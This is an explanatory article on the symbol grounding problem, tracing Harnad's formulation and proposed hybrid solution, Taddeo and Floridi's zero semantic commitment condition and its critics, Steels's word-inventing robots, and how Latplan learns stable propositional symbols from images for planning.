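# The symbol grounding problem in systems that learn their own symbols

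## What the symbol grounding problem is

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a machine can mean something without a person to interpret them. A symbol here is a discrete token (a word, a label, a bit in memory) that combines with other tokens by rules and that someone takes to stand for something, called its referent. A symbol is grounded when something other than more symbols connects it to its referent. A riding school's database program may sort, count and match thousands of records containing the word "horse" without a mistake, but it does this by comparing letters, and only a person reading the screen connects the word to horses.

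The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in 1987 and gave its best-known statement in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He was challenging the view, prevalent in cognitive theory for years, that the mind is a symbol system and thinking is the manipulation of symbols. That view doesn't explain how the mind's symbols get their meaning, since there is no one inside the head to interpret them. Students still encounter the problem in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which presents it as a criticism of logical approaches to meaning.

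### Symbol systems in the strict sense

Harnad used "symbol system" more narrowly than most people do. His definition has eight parts, which he drew from the founders of the theory of computation and from philosophers who modelled the mind on it. The tokens are physical and arbitrary, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer. They are manipulated by explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, not their meaning. Simple tokens combine into composite ones, and the entire system, including the rules, can be systematically interpreted, for example as describing states of affairs.

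A thermostat does not meet this definition. It behaves as if it were following the rule "turn the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above", but it does not contain that rule. To follow a rule in Harnad's sense, a device must contain the rule as a string of parts that can also be used in other strings. A single internal state with a plausible label does not qualify as symbolic either, because "being symbolic is a systematic property". If "horse" stands for horses, every string containing "horse" must make sense with that meaning.

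The condition that a symbol system be interpretable requires only that someone could assign it a consistent meaning. The system need not contain that meaning. An algebra program can meet all eight conditions, and it would run exactly the same way if its variables stood for prices, distances or nothing.

### The room and the dictionary

Harnad took the worry from a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the characters by shape. By following the rules, he produces answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

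The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from Searle's much broader one, that minds must come from biological processes. Harnad needed only the narrow conclusion. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle targeted both neural networks and symbolic programs, while Harnad targeted only symbolic programs and thought the symbol grounding problem had a solution.

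Harnad's own example is a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Suppose you have to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Each definition is made of more characters you cannot read, and so are the definitions of those characters. Harnad called this difficult but not hopeless, since cryptologists do something like it when they decipher ancient scripts. They succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Now suppose you have to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. Harnad thought this was impossible, and closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

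*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, 2014) quantified the argument by estimating how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others in a dictionary by look-up. It treated a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. If some definitions form a circle, a reader who knows none of the words in it cannot learn any of them by look-up. The reader must therefore know at least one word in every circle, and can then learn the rest by looking them up in the right order. Repeatedly removing every word that was not used to define any remaining word left between 7% and 12% of the four dictionaries studied. The smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others was about 1% of the dictionary.

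The figure is rough, because the analysis ignored syntax and used only the first meaning of each word. It still shows that most of a vocabulary can get its meaning from other words, and that only a small part must get its meaning some other way to stop the regress. That part doesn't have to be any particular list of words, since Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found a huge number of different smallest sets in each dictionary.

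Defenders of the symbolic view replied that the symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way", perhaps by attaching a camera. Harnad answered that "in the right way" doesn't explain the difficult part. A camera delivers patterns of light, and most of what a theory of cognition was supposed to explain is how a system works out which of those patterns come from horses.

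Harnad claimed less about what the problem implies for engineering than his readers sometimes do. He wrote in a note that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If an automated dictionary works, there is no reason to require that its symbols have meaning of their own. But he suspected that ungrounded programs would keep failing in characteristic ways. One of his examples was a program that describes a scene fluently but does not "know" that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room.

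That suspicion has held up less well than the rest of the argument. Harnad had added that the dictionary task would be just as impossible for a learner who had all of Chinese literature. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, have since learned to converse fluently from roughly that kind of material. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) conceded that nobody could honestly deny being surprised by this. He maintains that such models do not understand, because they lack *direct* grounding, a link from words to things through the senses and action. Definitions and descriptions give only indirect grounding, which in his view depends on direct grounding. The success of language models therefore counts against the prediction that ungrounded symbols must break down in use, but it does little to settle whether the models understand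 what the words mean.

### Harnad's proposed solution

Harnad built his proposal from the bottom up, starting with two things people can do when they see horses. They can *discriminate*, which means judging whether two views are the same and how alike they are. They can also *identify*, which means giving one name to all views of horses, but not to views of mules, donkeys or stones.

Harnad proposed *iconic representations* to explain discrimination. These are internal analogues of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shapes a horse projects onto the retina. To compare two views, the system superimposes their icons and registers the mismatch, which it can do without naming the objects or knowing what they are.

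Icons are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A system can't tell from stored horse icons alone whether a new icon shows a horse or a donkey. It needs *categorical representations*, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from non-members they might be confused with. Harnad called these features invariant. A few of the filters that pick them out may be innate, but evolution could hardly have provided one for every category people would need, so most must be learned.

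Iconic and categorical representations are not symbols, and in Harnad's view they don't yet mean anything. An icon of a horse no more means a horse than a camera image does. The categorical representation causally connects horses, through the senses, to a response that the system makes when horses are present. That response can be an arbitrary token, "horse", which serves as an elementary name. A set of such names is still only what Harnad called "an inert taxonomy". The names become symbols in the strict sense when the system can combine them by rule into statements about category membership.

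His example is the zebra. Suppose that a learner has acquired the names "horse" and "stripes" from experience and applies both reliably. Someone then supplies a definition in words alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

A learner that has never seen a zebra can name the first one it sees if it has already grounded "horse" and "stripes" and has learned that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Its filters for horses and stripes both respond, and it uses the definition to apply the name "zebra". The new name is grounded through the two names in its definition. Harnad held that the rest of a language could grow in this way from an elementary set of grounded names, with the help of a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all".

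Let h(x) be 1 when the horse filter responds to a thing x and 0 when it does not, and let s(x) be the same for the stripe filter. The definition of a zebra sets z(x) = 1 exactly when both are 1. If the horse filter also responds to donkeys, a donkey with painted stripes will count as a zebra, because a composed symbol inherits its parts' errors as well as their grounding. The definition also works only if both filters respond to the same object. A brown horse in front of a striped awning would trigger both filters if each responded to the whole scene, so something has to divide the scene into objects first.

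Harnad insisted only that some set of elementary names must be grounded directly, not that "horse" is one of them. He also allowed that this grounding could contain mistakes. People might first have applied "gold" to fool's gold, and later revised the features they used to recognise gold while still trying to pick out the same thing.

### Why the proposal needs a learning machine

Harnad acknowledged that his scheme did not explain how a system finds the invariant features. He proposed using neural networks, then usually called connectionist systems, to find them. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. In Harnad's plan, the network receives icons together with feedback about their names. It strengthens the combinations of features that reliably go with each name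 until no confusions remain.

He did not think that networks were enough on their own. By his definition they were not symbol systems, because their patterns of activity did not break apart and recombine according to a formal syntax. They therefore avoided the grounding problem, but they also lacked the systematic meanings that language and logic seem to need. He wanted a hybrid in which a network connects names to things and a symbol system combines the names.

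Critics disputed whether such features exist, arguing that all the views of all horses have nothing in common. Harnad replied that people do sort horses from other things, so something in the input must make this possible, and that nobody had yet searched for it properly. The necessary learning algorithms were new, and he wrote that their power "remains to be tested". His solution therefore depends on an empirical assumption about what a learning system can extract from raw input, so learning systems are the natural place to test it.

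Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad ran a small test of this kind in 2000. In *From robotic toil to symbolic theft*, they trained networks to name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles directly from images of 50 × 50 pixels. The networks could then acquire a higher category, such as "symmetric" as against "asymmetric", either through more training on images, which the researchers called toil, or by the zebra route, which they called theft, where the network received only a combination of names it already had. Learning a category tends to make a network's internal responses more alike within the category and less alike between categories, so the researchers examined these responses to see whether grounding had passed to the new name. The paper sets out the designs and input conditions under which this transfer happens. It cleanly demonstrates the mechanism on a toy problem, but people chose the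 categories and supplied the names, which is not allowed under stricter versions of the grounding problem.

Harnad proposed checking any candidate solution in two ways. The system must meet the eight formal conditions for a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He granted that passing both checks would not guarantee that the system had captured meaning as a person experiences it. Critics object that a link to sensory input connects a representation only to another representation, not to the object itself.

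### States, actions and learned codes

Much of the later work comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Researchers in this field often use the term "symbol grounding" more loosely than Harnad did. *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* (2019) defines it as the unsupervised process of mapping large, noisy, continuous inputs to a compact set of discrete entities. Such a mapping could exist without determining what, if anything, those entities refer to.

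The usual tool for building one is an *encoder*, the part of a neural network that turns an input x, such as an image, into a short internal code z. Each number or bit in the code is a *latent variable*. An autoencoder adds a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code, and training minimizes the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. This requires the code to keep enough information to rebuild the image, but it doesn't specify what any latent variable should stand for.

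If every latent variable is a bit, a program can treat each one as a *proposition*, a statement that is true or false of the present state. Harnad's later work makes a related distinction: a word such as "cat" has a referent, but only a proposition such as "the cat is on the mat" can be true or false. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definitions from planning. A *state* is the set of true propositions, and the planner treats all others as false. An *action* consists of *preconditions*, which specify which propositions must be true and which must be false before it can happen, and *effects*, which specify which propositions it makes true and which it makes false.

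A program that controls a robot arm might describe a scene with three propositions: the cup is on the table, the hand is empty, and the hand holds the cup. At the start, the first two are true and the third is false, which the program stores as 110. The preconditions of the action "pick up" are the first two propositions. Its effects make both of them false and the third true, so the new state is 001. A planner combines such actions in sequence until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal.

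The planner never uses the meanings of the English names, so it would find the same plan in the same way if we renamed the propositions z1, z2 and z3 and the action a1. Removing the names is safe in this example because a person chose them and knows what they meant. Latplan, built by Asai and colleagues, learns its own propositions and actions from unlabelled pairs of images. One of its learned actions requires, among other things, that z36 be true and z16 false, and it makes z60 true and z87 false. The rules are explicit and the propositions combine, as Harnad's definition requires, but no person decided what the propositions stand for.

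Asking whether z36 has a meaning of its own runs together four questions, and a system can pass on one and fail on another:

- Does anything tie the bit to its input, so that the same scene, seen again with a little noise, gives it the same value?
- Does training fix which meaning the bit has, or would some other meaning have fitted the data and the training objective equally well?
- Does the bit refer to something in the world, such as the place of a tile in a puzzle, or only to a pattern in the images?
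- Can people work out what the bit stands for, and rely on that reading in cases they have not checked?

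## Symbols supplied by people and symbols generated by the system

Latplan's developers describe it as a system that generates its own symbols. In most machine learning, the system instead learns to apply categories that people already have.

Applying a category means learning which inputs belong under an existing heading. Generating one means drawing the boundary that makes some inputs count as the same and others as different, then attaching a token to whatever falls inside. A new postal worker who learns which parcels count as "fragile" is applying a category. Someone who sorts a box of buttons into piles and makes up a name for each pile is generating categories. The resulting behaviour may look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing where the categories came from.

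### A classifier and a clustering program

Suppose people label photographs "horse", "donkey" or "zebra", and a neural network learns to give each photograph its human label. The network may well learn features that nobody specified, such as the length of the ears, but people supply its categories. It can't merge horses and donkeys into one category, because training would count the merger as an error. If people relabel the same photographs "indoors" and "outdoors", the same procedure produces a network that sorts them by setting instead of by animal.

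A clustering program gets the photographs without labels. In one common method, k-means, the user specifies only the number of groups. The program places that many provisional centres among the data, assigns each photograph to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between photographs and their centres.

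Suppose a system sorts four photographs into two groups, using two numbers for each, the size of the animal and the brightness of the picture: (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The best grouping is the one with the smallest total squared distance between the photographs and the centres of their groups. Sorting by size puts every photograph 1 unit from its centre, for a total of 4. Sorting by brightness puts each one 1.5 units away, for a total of 9, so the best grouping is by size. If brightness is recorded on a scale twice as fine, every 2 becomes a 4. Sorting by size then gives a total of 16 and sorting by brightness still gives 9, so the best grouping is by brightness. A person's choice of units made brightness a category, although nobody decided that it should be one.

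Did the program generate that category, or did the person who chose the units slip it in?

### The zero semantic commitment condition

The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), proposed a very strict standard for answering such questions. They called it the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition, and it has three clauses:

- **(a)** Nothing semantic may be built in. A solution can't assume that the agent starts out with meanings already installed.
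- **(b)** Nothing semantic may come from outside. Nobody who already has a command of meanings may load them into the agent.
- **(c)** The agent may have capacities and resources of its own, such as computation, perception, movement and ways of learning, provided that these are not themselves semantic.

Only an agent that works out its own meanings from scratch, by interacting with its environment and with other agents, can satisfy all three conditions. Taddeo and Floridi accepted that engineers can build machines whose symbols are grounded somehow, but they asked whether a machine could ground its symbols autonomously.

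The classifier fails clause (b) because its labels come from people. Taddeo and Floridi thought that networks trained without labels fail too, because a person has to code their built-in biases and feature detectors and later check whether the resulting groups make sense.

The complaint about checking is weak, because inspecting the groups after training shows whether they are useful but doesn't change them. The complaint about biases is much stronger, as the four photographs show, but it succeeds only if a bias is a *semantic* resource. A unit of brightness isn't about anything, and it looks like the computational and perceptual equipment that clause (c) allows. Taddeo and Floridi give no test for distinguishing such equipment from semantic resources, and much of the later dispute concerns this gap.

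Floridi has since applied a similar standard to language models. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that these models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, because they exploit text that people have already grounded. Their formal framework traces two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions about the world. On one route the person consults reliable content and interprets it, and on the other the person prompts a model and interprets the output. The model's answer is sound when every proposition the person reads into it is among those that a well-informed person could have drawn from the content:

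P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the person's situation, including background knowledge and the question. An answer can be sound in this sense and still be false if the human content was wrong. In this framework, people also have a separate link from experience to the world that the model lacks. The diagram makes this claim precise but doesn't prove it.

### Eight proposals and one verdict

Taddeo and Floridi used the Z condition to assess eight proposed solutions, and concluded that all eight broke it.

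Taddeo and Floridi called the first family of proposals representationalist, because a symbol gets its meaning from a representation that the agent abstracts from what it perceives. Harnad's hybrid of a neural network and a symbol system belongs to this family. Mayo's proposal, in which categories form around the tasks an agent has to perform, also belongs to it, as does Sun's, whose program CLARION learns from rewards which actions lead to its goals. Taddeo and Floridi objected that the programmer supplies the tasks, the goals and the rewards.

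The semi-representationalist proposals keep the representations but try to derive them from how robots work. Davidsson combined machine learning with computer vision, Vogt had robots name objects for each other, and Rosenstein and Cohen had robots group their experiences by how they unfold over time.

Non-representationalist approaches try to do without representations. Billard and Dautenhahn had simulated robots learn a vocabulary by imitating a teacher robot that knew all of it from the start. Varshavskaya worked with Kismet, a robotic head that could learn to ask for a green object by saying "green". Taddeo and Floridi considered this little better than loading a lookup table, because the trainer had already connected the word with the object. They also doubted that the word named a colour, since Kismet might be using "green" as a proper name for that one object, the way someone might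 call a black dog "Blackie".

Rosenstein and Cohen's proposal came closest to passing. Its robot, which Taddeo and Floridi call ROS, gets no labels and has no teacher. It measures its distance from an object at regular intervals and plots the readings against time. If the distance is 2,000 millimetres at one moment and 2,015 at the next, the robot is moving away. Similar encounters produce similar curves, so the curves fall into groups. In a simulation of pursuit and avoidance, 100 interactions between agents yielded six typical curves, with categories such as "chase", "contact" and "escape". Each category is supposed to get its meaning from the predictions it allows. An agent that recognises the beginning of a chase can predict how the encounter will continue.

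Taddeo and Floridi replied that the coordinate system is itself a semantic framework, and that the programmer imposed it. Treating a row of numbers as distances at successive times is already an interpretation.

This argument rules out too much. The programmer did decide that distance was worth measuring, and that decision affects which categories can form. But the grouping procedure only compares numbers, and would run the same way if they were temperatures. If storing readings in a particular format breaks the Z condition, it's hard to see what clause (c) still permits, since every sensor outputs readings in some format.

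### Meaning from action

Two years later, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2007) proposed that the first meanings are internal states that an agent enters when it acts. They wanted these meanings to arise without any interpretation. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory and senses light and dark. It contains two machines. Machine 1 deals with the environment, and machine 2 deals only with the states of machine 1.

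1. FOTOC acts, for example by turning 30 degrees to the left. The interaction e puts machine 1 into an internal state S = f(e). A turn of 15 degrees may produce the same state, if the hardware doesn't distinguish angles.
2. Machine 1 passes the state, uninterpreted, to machine 2, which reads it more coarsely. Machine 2 may be unable to tell a left turn from a right turn.
3. Machine 2 searches its memory for a state that it can't distinguish from the new one. If it finds one, it uses the same symbol again. This is the performing rule.
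4. If it finds none, it takes an unused symbol from its set and stores the symbol together with the state. This is the storing rule.

The symbol is therefore a function of a function, g(f(e)). Because machine 2 is coarse, one symbol can cover a class of actions, such as "turning", and nobody has to tell the robot that left and right turns are alike. FOTOC's symbol is associated with the state that turning produces, not with a goal such as avoiding an obstacle.

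The robot still has to acquire the performing rule. Taddeo and Floridi imagined a first generation of agents that pair states and symbols haphazardly. They then added Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections with use, so a pairing that happens to recur becomes stable. The agents acquire this way of learning through simulated evolution, in which they get energy from each part of the environment and some parts reward agents that form stable pairings. Agents begin to communicate only later. One agent utters its symbol for the state it enters when it hides from a predator. Another agent hides, survives, and comes to associate the symbol with its own hiding state.

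Taddeo and Floridi reported no experiment with such a robot and didn't think they needed one. They considered the problem "solved" if someone had described a possible process by which an agent could ground its symbols without breaking the Z condition. It didn't have to be the only such process or the one that animals use.

Taddeo and Floridi are much more lenient in 2007 than they were in 2005. In 2005 they counted the built-in biases of a clustering network as semantic resources. In 2007 they treat the built-in coarseness of FOTOC's two machines as harmless hardware, although it determines which actions share a symbol, much as the network's units determined which photographs belonged together. They had also rejected Sun's appeal to evolution because a programmer chooses what counts as fitness. In 2007 they answer that the environment does the selecting, which is fair for animals, but somebody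 has to write the environment in a simulation.

### Mistakes and goals

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka argued that the solution breaks its authors' own condition, although she considered it one of the best-developed attempts so far. She found its account of the relation between symbols and internal states far too permissive, and its notion of action defective. Her most damaging point is that FOTOC's symbols can't misrepresent anything, so they are of no use to FOTOC itself, and it is unclear why the system should have grounded symbols at all.

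Suppose a fault puts FOTOC into its turning state while it is standing still, so Machine 2 produces the symbol for turning. An observer would call this a mistake, but if the symbol's meaning is the internal state, Machine 2 has used the symbol correctly and the robot has no error to notice or fix. This matters because, as Bielecka and Miłkowski explain in *Representationalism and Rationality*, an agent must be able to misrepresent things to learn from its mistakes.

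Vincent Müller, another philosopher, doubted that any solution could meet the Z condition. His *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015) starts from the idea that an agent needs goals before anything can mean something to it. A symbol has meaning only if it can be used rightly or wrongly, and without goals nothing the agent does is better or worse than anything else. But innate goals seem to break clause (a), and goals supplied by a programmer seem to break clause (b).

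This gives Taddeo and Floridi a dilemma. If FOTOC has goals, it has the kind of built-in or imported standard of success that led them to reject CLARION and Kismet. If it has no goals, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and there is no reason to say that its states mean anything. Taddeo and Floridi themselves had used sunflowers as an example of behaviour that looks purposeful but needs no semantic resources.

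Müller accepts that plants and protozoa have goals without having meanings. If so, a goal isn't a semantic resource in itself, and clause (c) could allow an agent to start with some goals. The Z condition might then be possible to meet. But the rewards given to CLARION would no longer automatically disqualify it, and the earlier verdicts on several of the eight proposals would be worth reconsidering.

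In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) also makes a broader argument, which doesn't depend on the Z condition, against the theory that the mind is a digital computer. Either the computer works on symbols that already have meanings, in which case computation can't explain where the meanings came from, or it works on meaningless symbols, in which case it has no intentions or interests with which to connect them to anything. Causal links alone can't settle what a symbol refers to, because it has too many of them. The word "gold" is causally linked to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Müller holds that picking out the right link involves a speaker's desire to refer to that metal with that word.

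This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that a camera and a wire are enough to ground a symbol. It is less clear that grounding requires a desire in the full sense, since a task can also make one of the links matter more than the others. This is roughly what happens in the experiments that Luc Steels, an AI researcher, offered as a solution to the symbol grounding problem.

### Robots that invent words

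Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, agrees with Taddeo and Floridi about the classifier. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could follow an order to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid, but its designers had decided in advance what "big" and "pyramid" should mean. With supervised learning, people don't have to program these meanings, but they still choose the examples and take the categories from a human language. Steels wanted robots to establish their own categories and words.

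The robots do this by playing a colour guessing game. Two robots look at the same table of colour samples, and one of them, the speaker, picks a sample at random, such as a red one among green and blue ones. The speaker then looks for a category that includes the red sample and excludes the rest. Each category is a stored prototype colour with a region around it. If no category separates the red sample from the others, the speaker adds a new prototype and adjusts its region over later games. If it has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer looks up the word, finds the sample that fits its own category for that word, and points to it. If it doesn't know the word, it guesses the meaning from the feedback after the failed game.

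After a success, both robots raise the score of the link between word and category and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used. The robots use successful words more often, which makes those words more successful, until the population settles on a shared vocabulary. Categories also have scores, and the robots' categories become more alike. In one experiment, 20 agents went from always failing at the game to almost always succeeding. Agents that practised telling colours apart without naming them also succeeded, but their categories varied much more between agents.

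People supplied the rules of the game, the ability to point, the colour sensors, and the procedures for adding prototypes and changing scores, but none of these specifies where blue ends and green begins. If the experimenters show the robots only shades of blue, the robots develop fine distinctions within blue. The robots thus generate their colour categories, in the sense defined at the start, in response to a task.

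In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi rejected Vogt's proposal, which used a game similar to Steels's. They objected that such games only spread symbols that already have meanings, and compared them to several people trying to learn Chinese from the same Chinese/Chinese dictionary. The comparison leaves out the cameras that let Steels's robots see the samples, whereas the learners have only the dictionary. To apply to Steels's robots, the objection must rest on how they form their categories, and so on whether a built-in way of comparing colours is a semantic resource.

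Müller objects that the programmers decided what would count as success in the game, and that it is success for them, not for the robots. He thinks Steels has partly modelled the function of language, but compares this to a model of lactation, which doesn't produce milk. Steels had already rejected this kind of comparison, which comes from Searle. He thinks meaning is more like money, which depends on agreements and institutions rather than on the metal in the coins, so economies kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira.

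The underlying disagreement is whether meaning is like milk or like money. If it is like money, a word that reliably gets a partner to point at the right sample has meaning, on a small scale. If meaning also requires an agent for whom the outcome matters, the game lacks such an agent, and more success at the game won't supply one.

Steels announced a solution, but Müller hardly regarded it as progress because the two had different problems in mind. Steels meant that researchers now know enough to build groups of agents that organise their own grounded symbols, and his test was whether the agents get better at the game. For Müller, the easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning does in behaviour, and he lists Steels's work among the answers to it. The hard problem is how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which he thinks involves conscious experience. He recommends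 working on the easy problem, and doesn't see why anyone would take on the much harder one that the Z condition sets.

The colour game doesn't cover how symbols relate to one another, which is part of even the easy problem. Each word in the game stands alone, and by Harnad's definition a token that never combines with others isn't yet a symbol. *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2011) concludes that the step from labels for things to relations among symbols needs the most research. Steels reports other experiments in which robots develop spatial terms and some grammar.

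## Learning propositions from images

Planning, unlike the colour game, needs symbols that combine, because a planner has to describe a whole situation and work out how an action would change it. Latplan, which Asai and Fukunaga introduced in 2018 and Asai developed with several other researchers until 2022, learns such symbols from pictures. Many newer systems take their vocabulary from language models, so Latplan is now a historical case, but it is still a good test of how much a machine can do without human categories.

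### From image pairs to a plan

The 8-puzzle is a 3 × 3 frame with eight sliding tiles and one gap. Latplan learns it from pairs of pictures that show the frame before and after one legal move. For a version with handwritten digits on the tiles, Asai and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs from the puzzle's 967,680 possible moves. Nobody labelled the pictures or named the moves, and nothing in the program refers to tiles, grids or sliding. Latplan's only assumptions are that the pictures show everything relevant and that an action always has the same result in the same state.

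Latplan uses these pairs to write a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard format for planning problems. *PDDL-ART* (2026), a paper on robot planning, explains that a PDDL task consists of a domain, which describes the properties of the world and the available actions, and a problem instance, which describes one scenario. Latplan produces the domain once, after training. A user then supplies new pictures of the starting position and the goal. Latplan turns each picture into a string of bits and passes the problem to Fast Downward, an ordinary planner that has no access to the pictures. The planner returns a sequence of learned actions. Since people can't read the bits, Latplan turns every state in the plan back into a picture.

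### The state autoencoder

The component that produces the propositions is an autoencoder whose internal code consists of bits. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a real number l for each bit. A high number favours "true" and a low one favours "false".
2. A function called Binary Concrete turns each l into a value z between 0 and 1.
3. The decoder rebuilds an image x̃ from all the values of z.
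4. Training computes a loss, which measures how bad the result is, and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it.

The Binary-Concrete function is

z = sigmoid((l + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ)

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose l = 2 and u = 0.4. The random part is then about −0.41, and the sum is 1.59. At a temperature of 5 the function gives z = 0.58, which is hardly a decision. At 0.5 it gives 0.96. As the temperature approaches zero, z approaches exactly 0 or 1. Asai and colleagues lowered it from 5 to 0.5 over the first half of training, so that the values started out soft and gradually hardened into bits.

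Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would be simpler, but it interferes with training. Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss, and a slight change usually has no effect on a rounded value. Rounding only after training doesn't work either, because the decoder wouldn't have learned to build pictures from only zeros and ones.

The random number makes each bit a weighted coin. At low temperatures it comes out true with probability q = sigmoid(l), which is 88% for l = 2 and 50% for l = 0. The loss has one term for the picture and one for these probabilities:

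loss = Σ (x − x̃)² / 2σ² + β Σ KL(q ‖ p)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, with σ fixed at 0.1. The second runs over the bits. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The designer chooses p, called the prior, before training. It is the probability that a bit is true when the picture gives no reason to set it either way. The number β sets how much this second term matters. (The full system adds further terms for the actions, which it learns at the same time.)

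The designer also chooses the number of bits. The digit puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, so 19 bits would be enough to give each its own code. Asai and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 300. In their final model of the puzzle, 225 bits varied from picture to picture. A person writing the same model by hand might use 81 propositions, one for each of the nine tiles (counting the gap) in each of the nine places.

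### A name and a referent

Asai and colleagues define a symbol as "a tuple of a name and a referent", which a program can look up by the name, such as z36. The referent can be any representation of the symbol's meaning, such as a truth value for a proposition, or a function that returns true or false for a predicate. The function can be written by a person or learned by a network. Under this definition, grounding means assigning referents to symbols.

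This is a much weaker requirement than Harnad's. It puts the referent inside the computer, so the riding school's database would have a grounded symbol as soon as it stored any function under the name "horse". Harnad wanted the system to be able to pick out actual horses, and every string containing the token to make sense under one interpretation. Latplan's output has much of the form he required, but 300 bits can form vastly more strings than the puzzle has arrangements, and the extra strings are not guaranteed to depict anything.

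In practice, Asai and colleagues require more of the symbols than their definition does. The same symbols must describe states new to Latplan, similar pictures of one state must receive the same code, and it must be possible to turn a code back into a picture. A hash function, which scrambles any file into a short string of bits, would give every picture a name but fail the second requirement, because changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. Early versions of Latplan had a milder form of the same problem.

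### Why an accurate picture is not enough

An autoencoder can rebuild a picture almost perfectly while some bits in its code flip at random. If the code has more bits than it needs, the decoder learns to give the spare ones almost no weight. Their values then make no visible difference to the rebuilt picture, so training to reduce pixel error does not make them stable. The planner has no information about which bits the decoder ignores, so it treats two strings that differ only in one of those bits as different states.

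In a much smaller hypothetical puzzle, a tile can be on the left, in the middle or on the right. Latplan encodes each picture with three bits. The first two give the tile's position (00 for left, 01 for middle, 11 for right) and the third is spare. One training pair shows the tile moving from left to middle, and the encoder produces the codes 000 and 010. A second pair shows the tile moving from middle to right. Its picture of the middle position is a little grainier, so the spare bit flips, and the codes are 011 and 110.

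The simplest version of Latplan turns each observed pair into an action whose preconditions are the entire first code. Starting from 000, the planner applies the first action and reaches 010, but the second action requires 011. The planner therefore finds no way to move the tile from left to right, although the solution takes two moves and the decoder would draw the same picture for 010 and 011.

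Even when a route still exists, spare bits waste search effort. Ten of them can give one real state 1,024 codes. Search programs save time by skipping states they have already visited, but they treat each code as a different state, so they may explore the same position repeatedly.

In *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, Asai and Kajino named this the symbol stability problem and identified two causes. The random number u can change the bits even when the picture is identical, and the picture itself can contain noise, for example from a shaking camera. A symbol is stable when it keeps the same referent for the same observation, within some tolerance for noise. They argued that manipulating symbols without this stability is pointless because the symbols are not tied to any particular concept.

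### Making the bits stable

The random number is useful during training, but afterwards Latplan can drop it and set the bit to true if l is zero or more and false otherwise. The same picture then always gets the same code.

Noise in the picture is harder to handle, and the original prior, the usual p = 0.5 for each bit, made it worse. A spare bit doesn't help to rebuild the picture, so only the KL term affects it, and that term is smallest when q = p. Training therefore pushes a spare bit towards q = 0.5, or l = 0. The step changes from false to true at that point, so even slight noise can flip the bit.

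Asai and colleagues replaced 0.5 with a small number ε, usually 0.1. The KL term for one bit becomes

KL = −H(q) + αq − log(1 − ε), where α = log((1 − ε)/ε)

H(q) is the entropy of the bit, which is largest when the bit is a fair coin. With ε = 0.5, α is zero, so making the KL term small just means making the bit random. With ε = 0.1, α is about 2.2, and the term αq penalizes the bit for being true. A spare bit then settles at q = 0.1, or l = −2.2, so noise has to raise l by 2.2 before the bit flips. A useful bit can still be true, because at β = 1 turning it on lowers the loss once it reduces the total squared error in the picture by about 0.04.

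Asai and colleagues compare this to the closed-world assumption in databases, which treats any statement as false unless there is evidence for it. For example, if an airline's timetable lists no flight to Oslo on Tuesday, readers take it that there isn't one.

The first Latplan had avoided the worst of the problem by accident. When Asai and Kajino examined its code, they found that the KL term had the wrong sign, so the program pushed bits away from randomness, the opposite of what the published formula should have done. They concluded that this error had been essential to the early success. Their own remedy in 2019, which they called zero-suppression, penalized every true bit and was a forerunner of the new prior.

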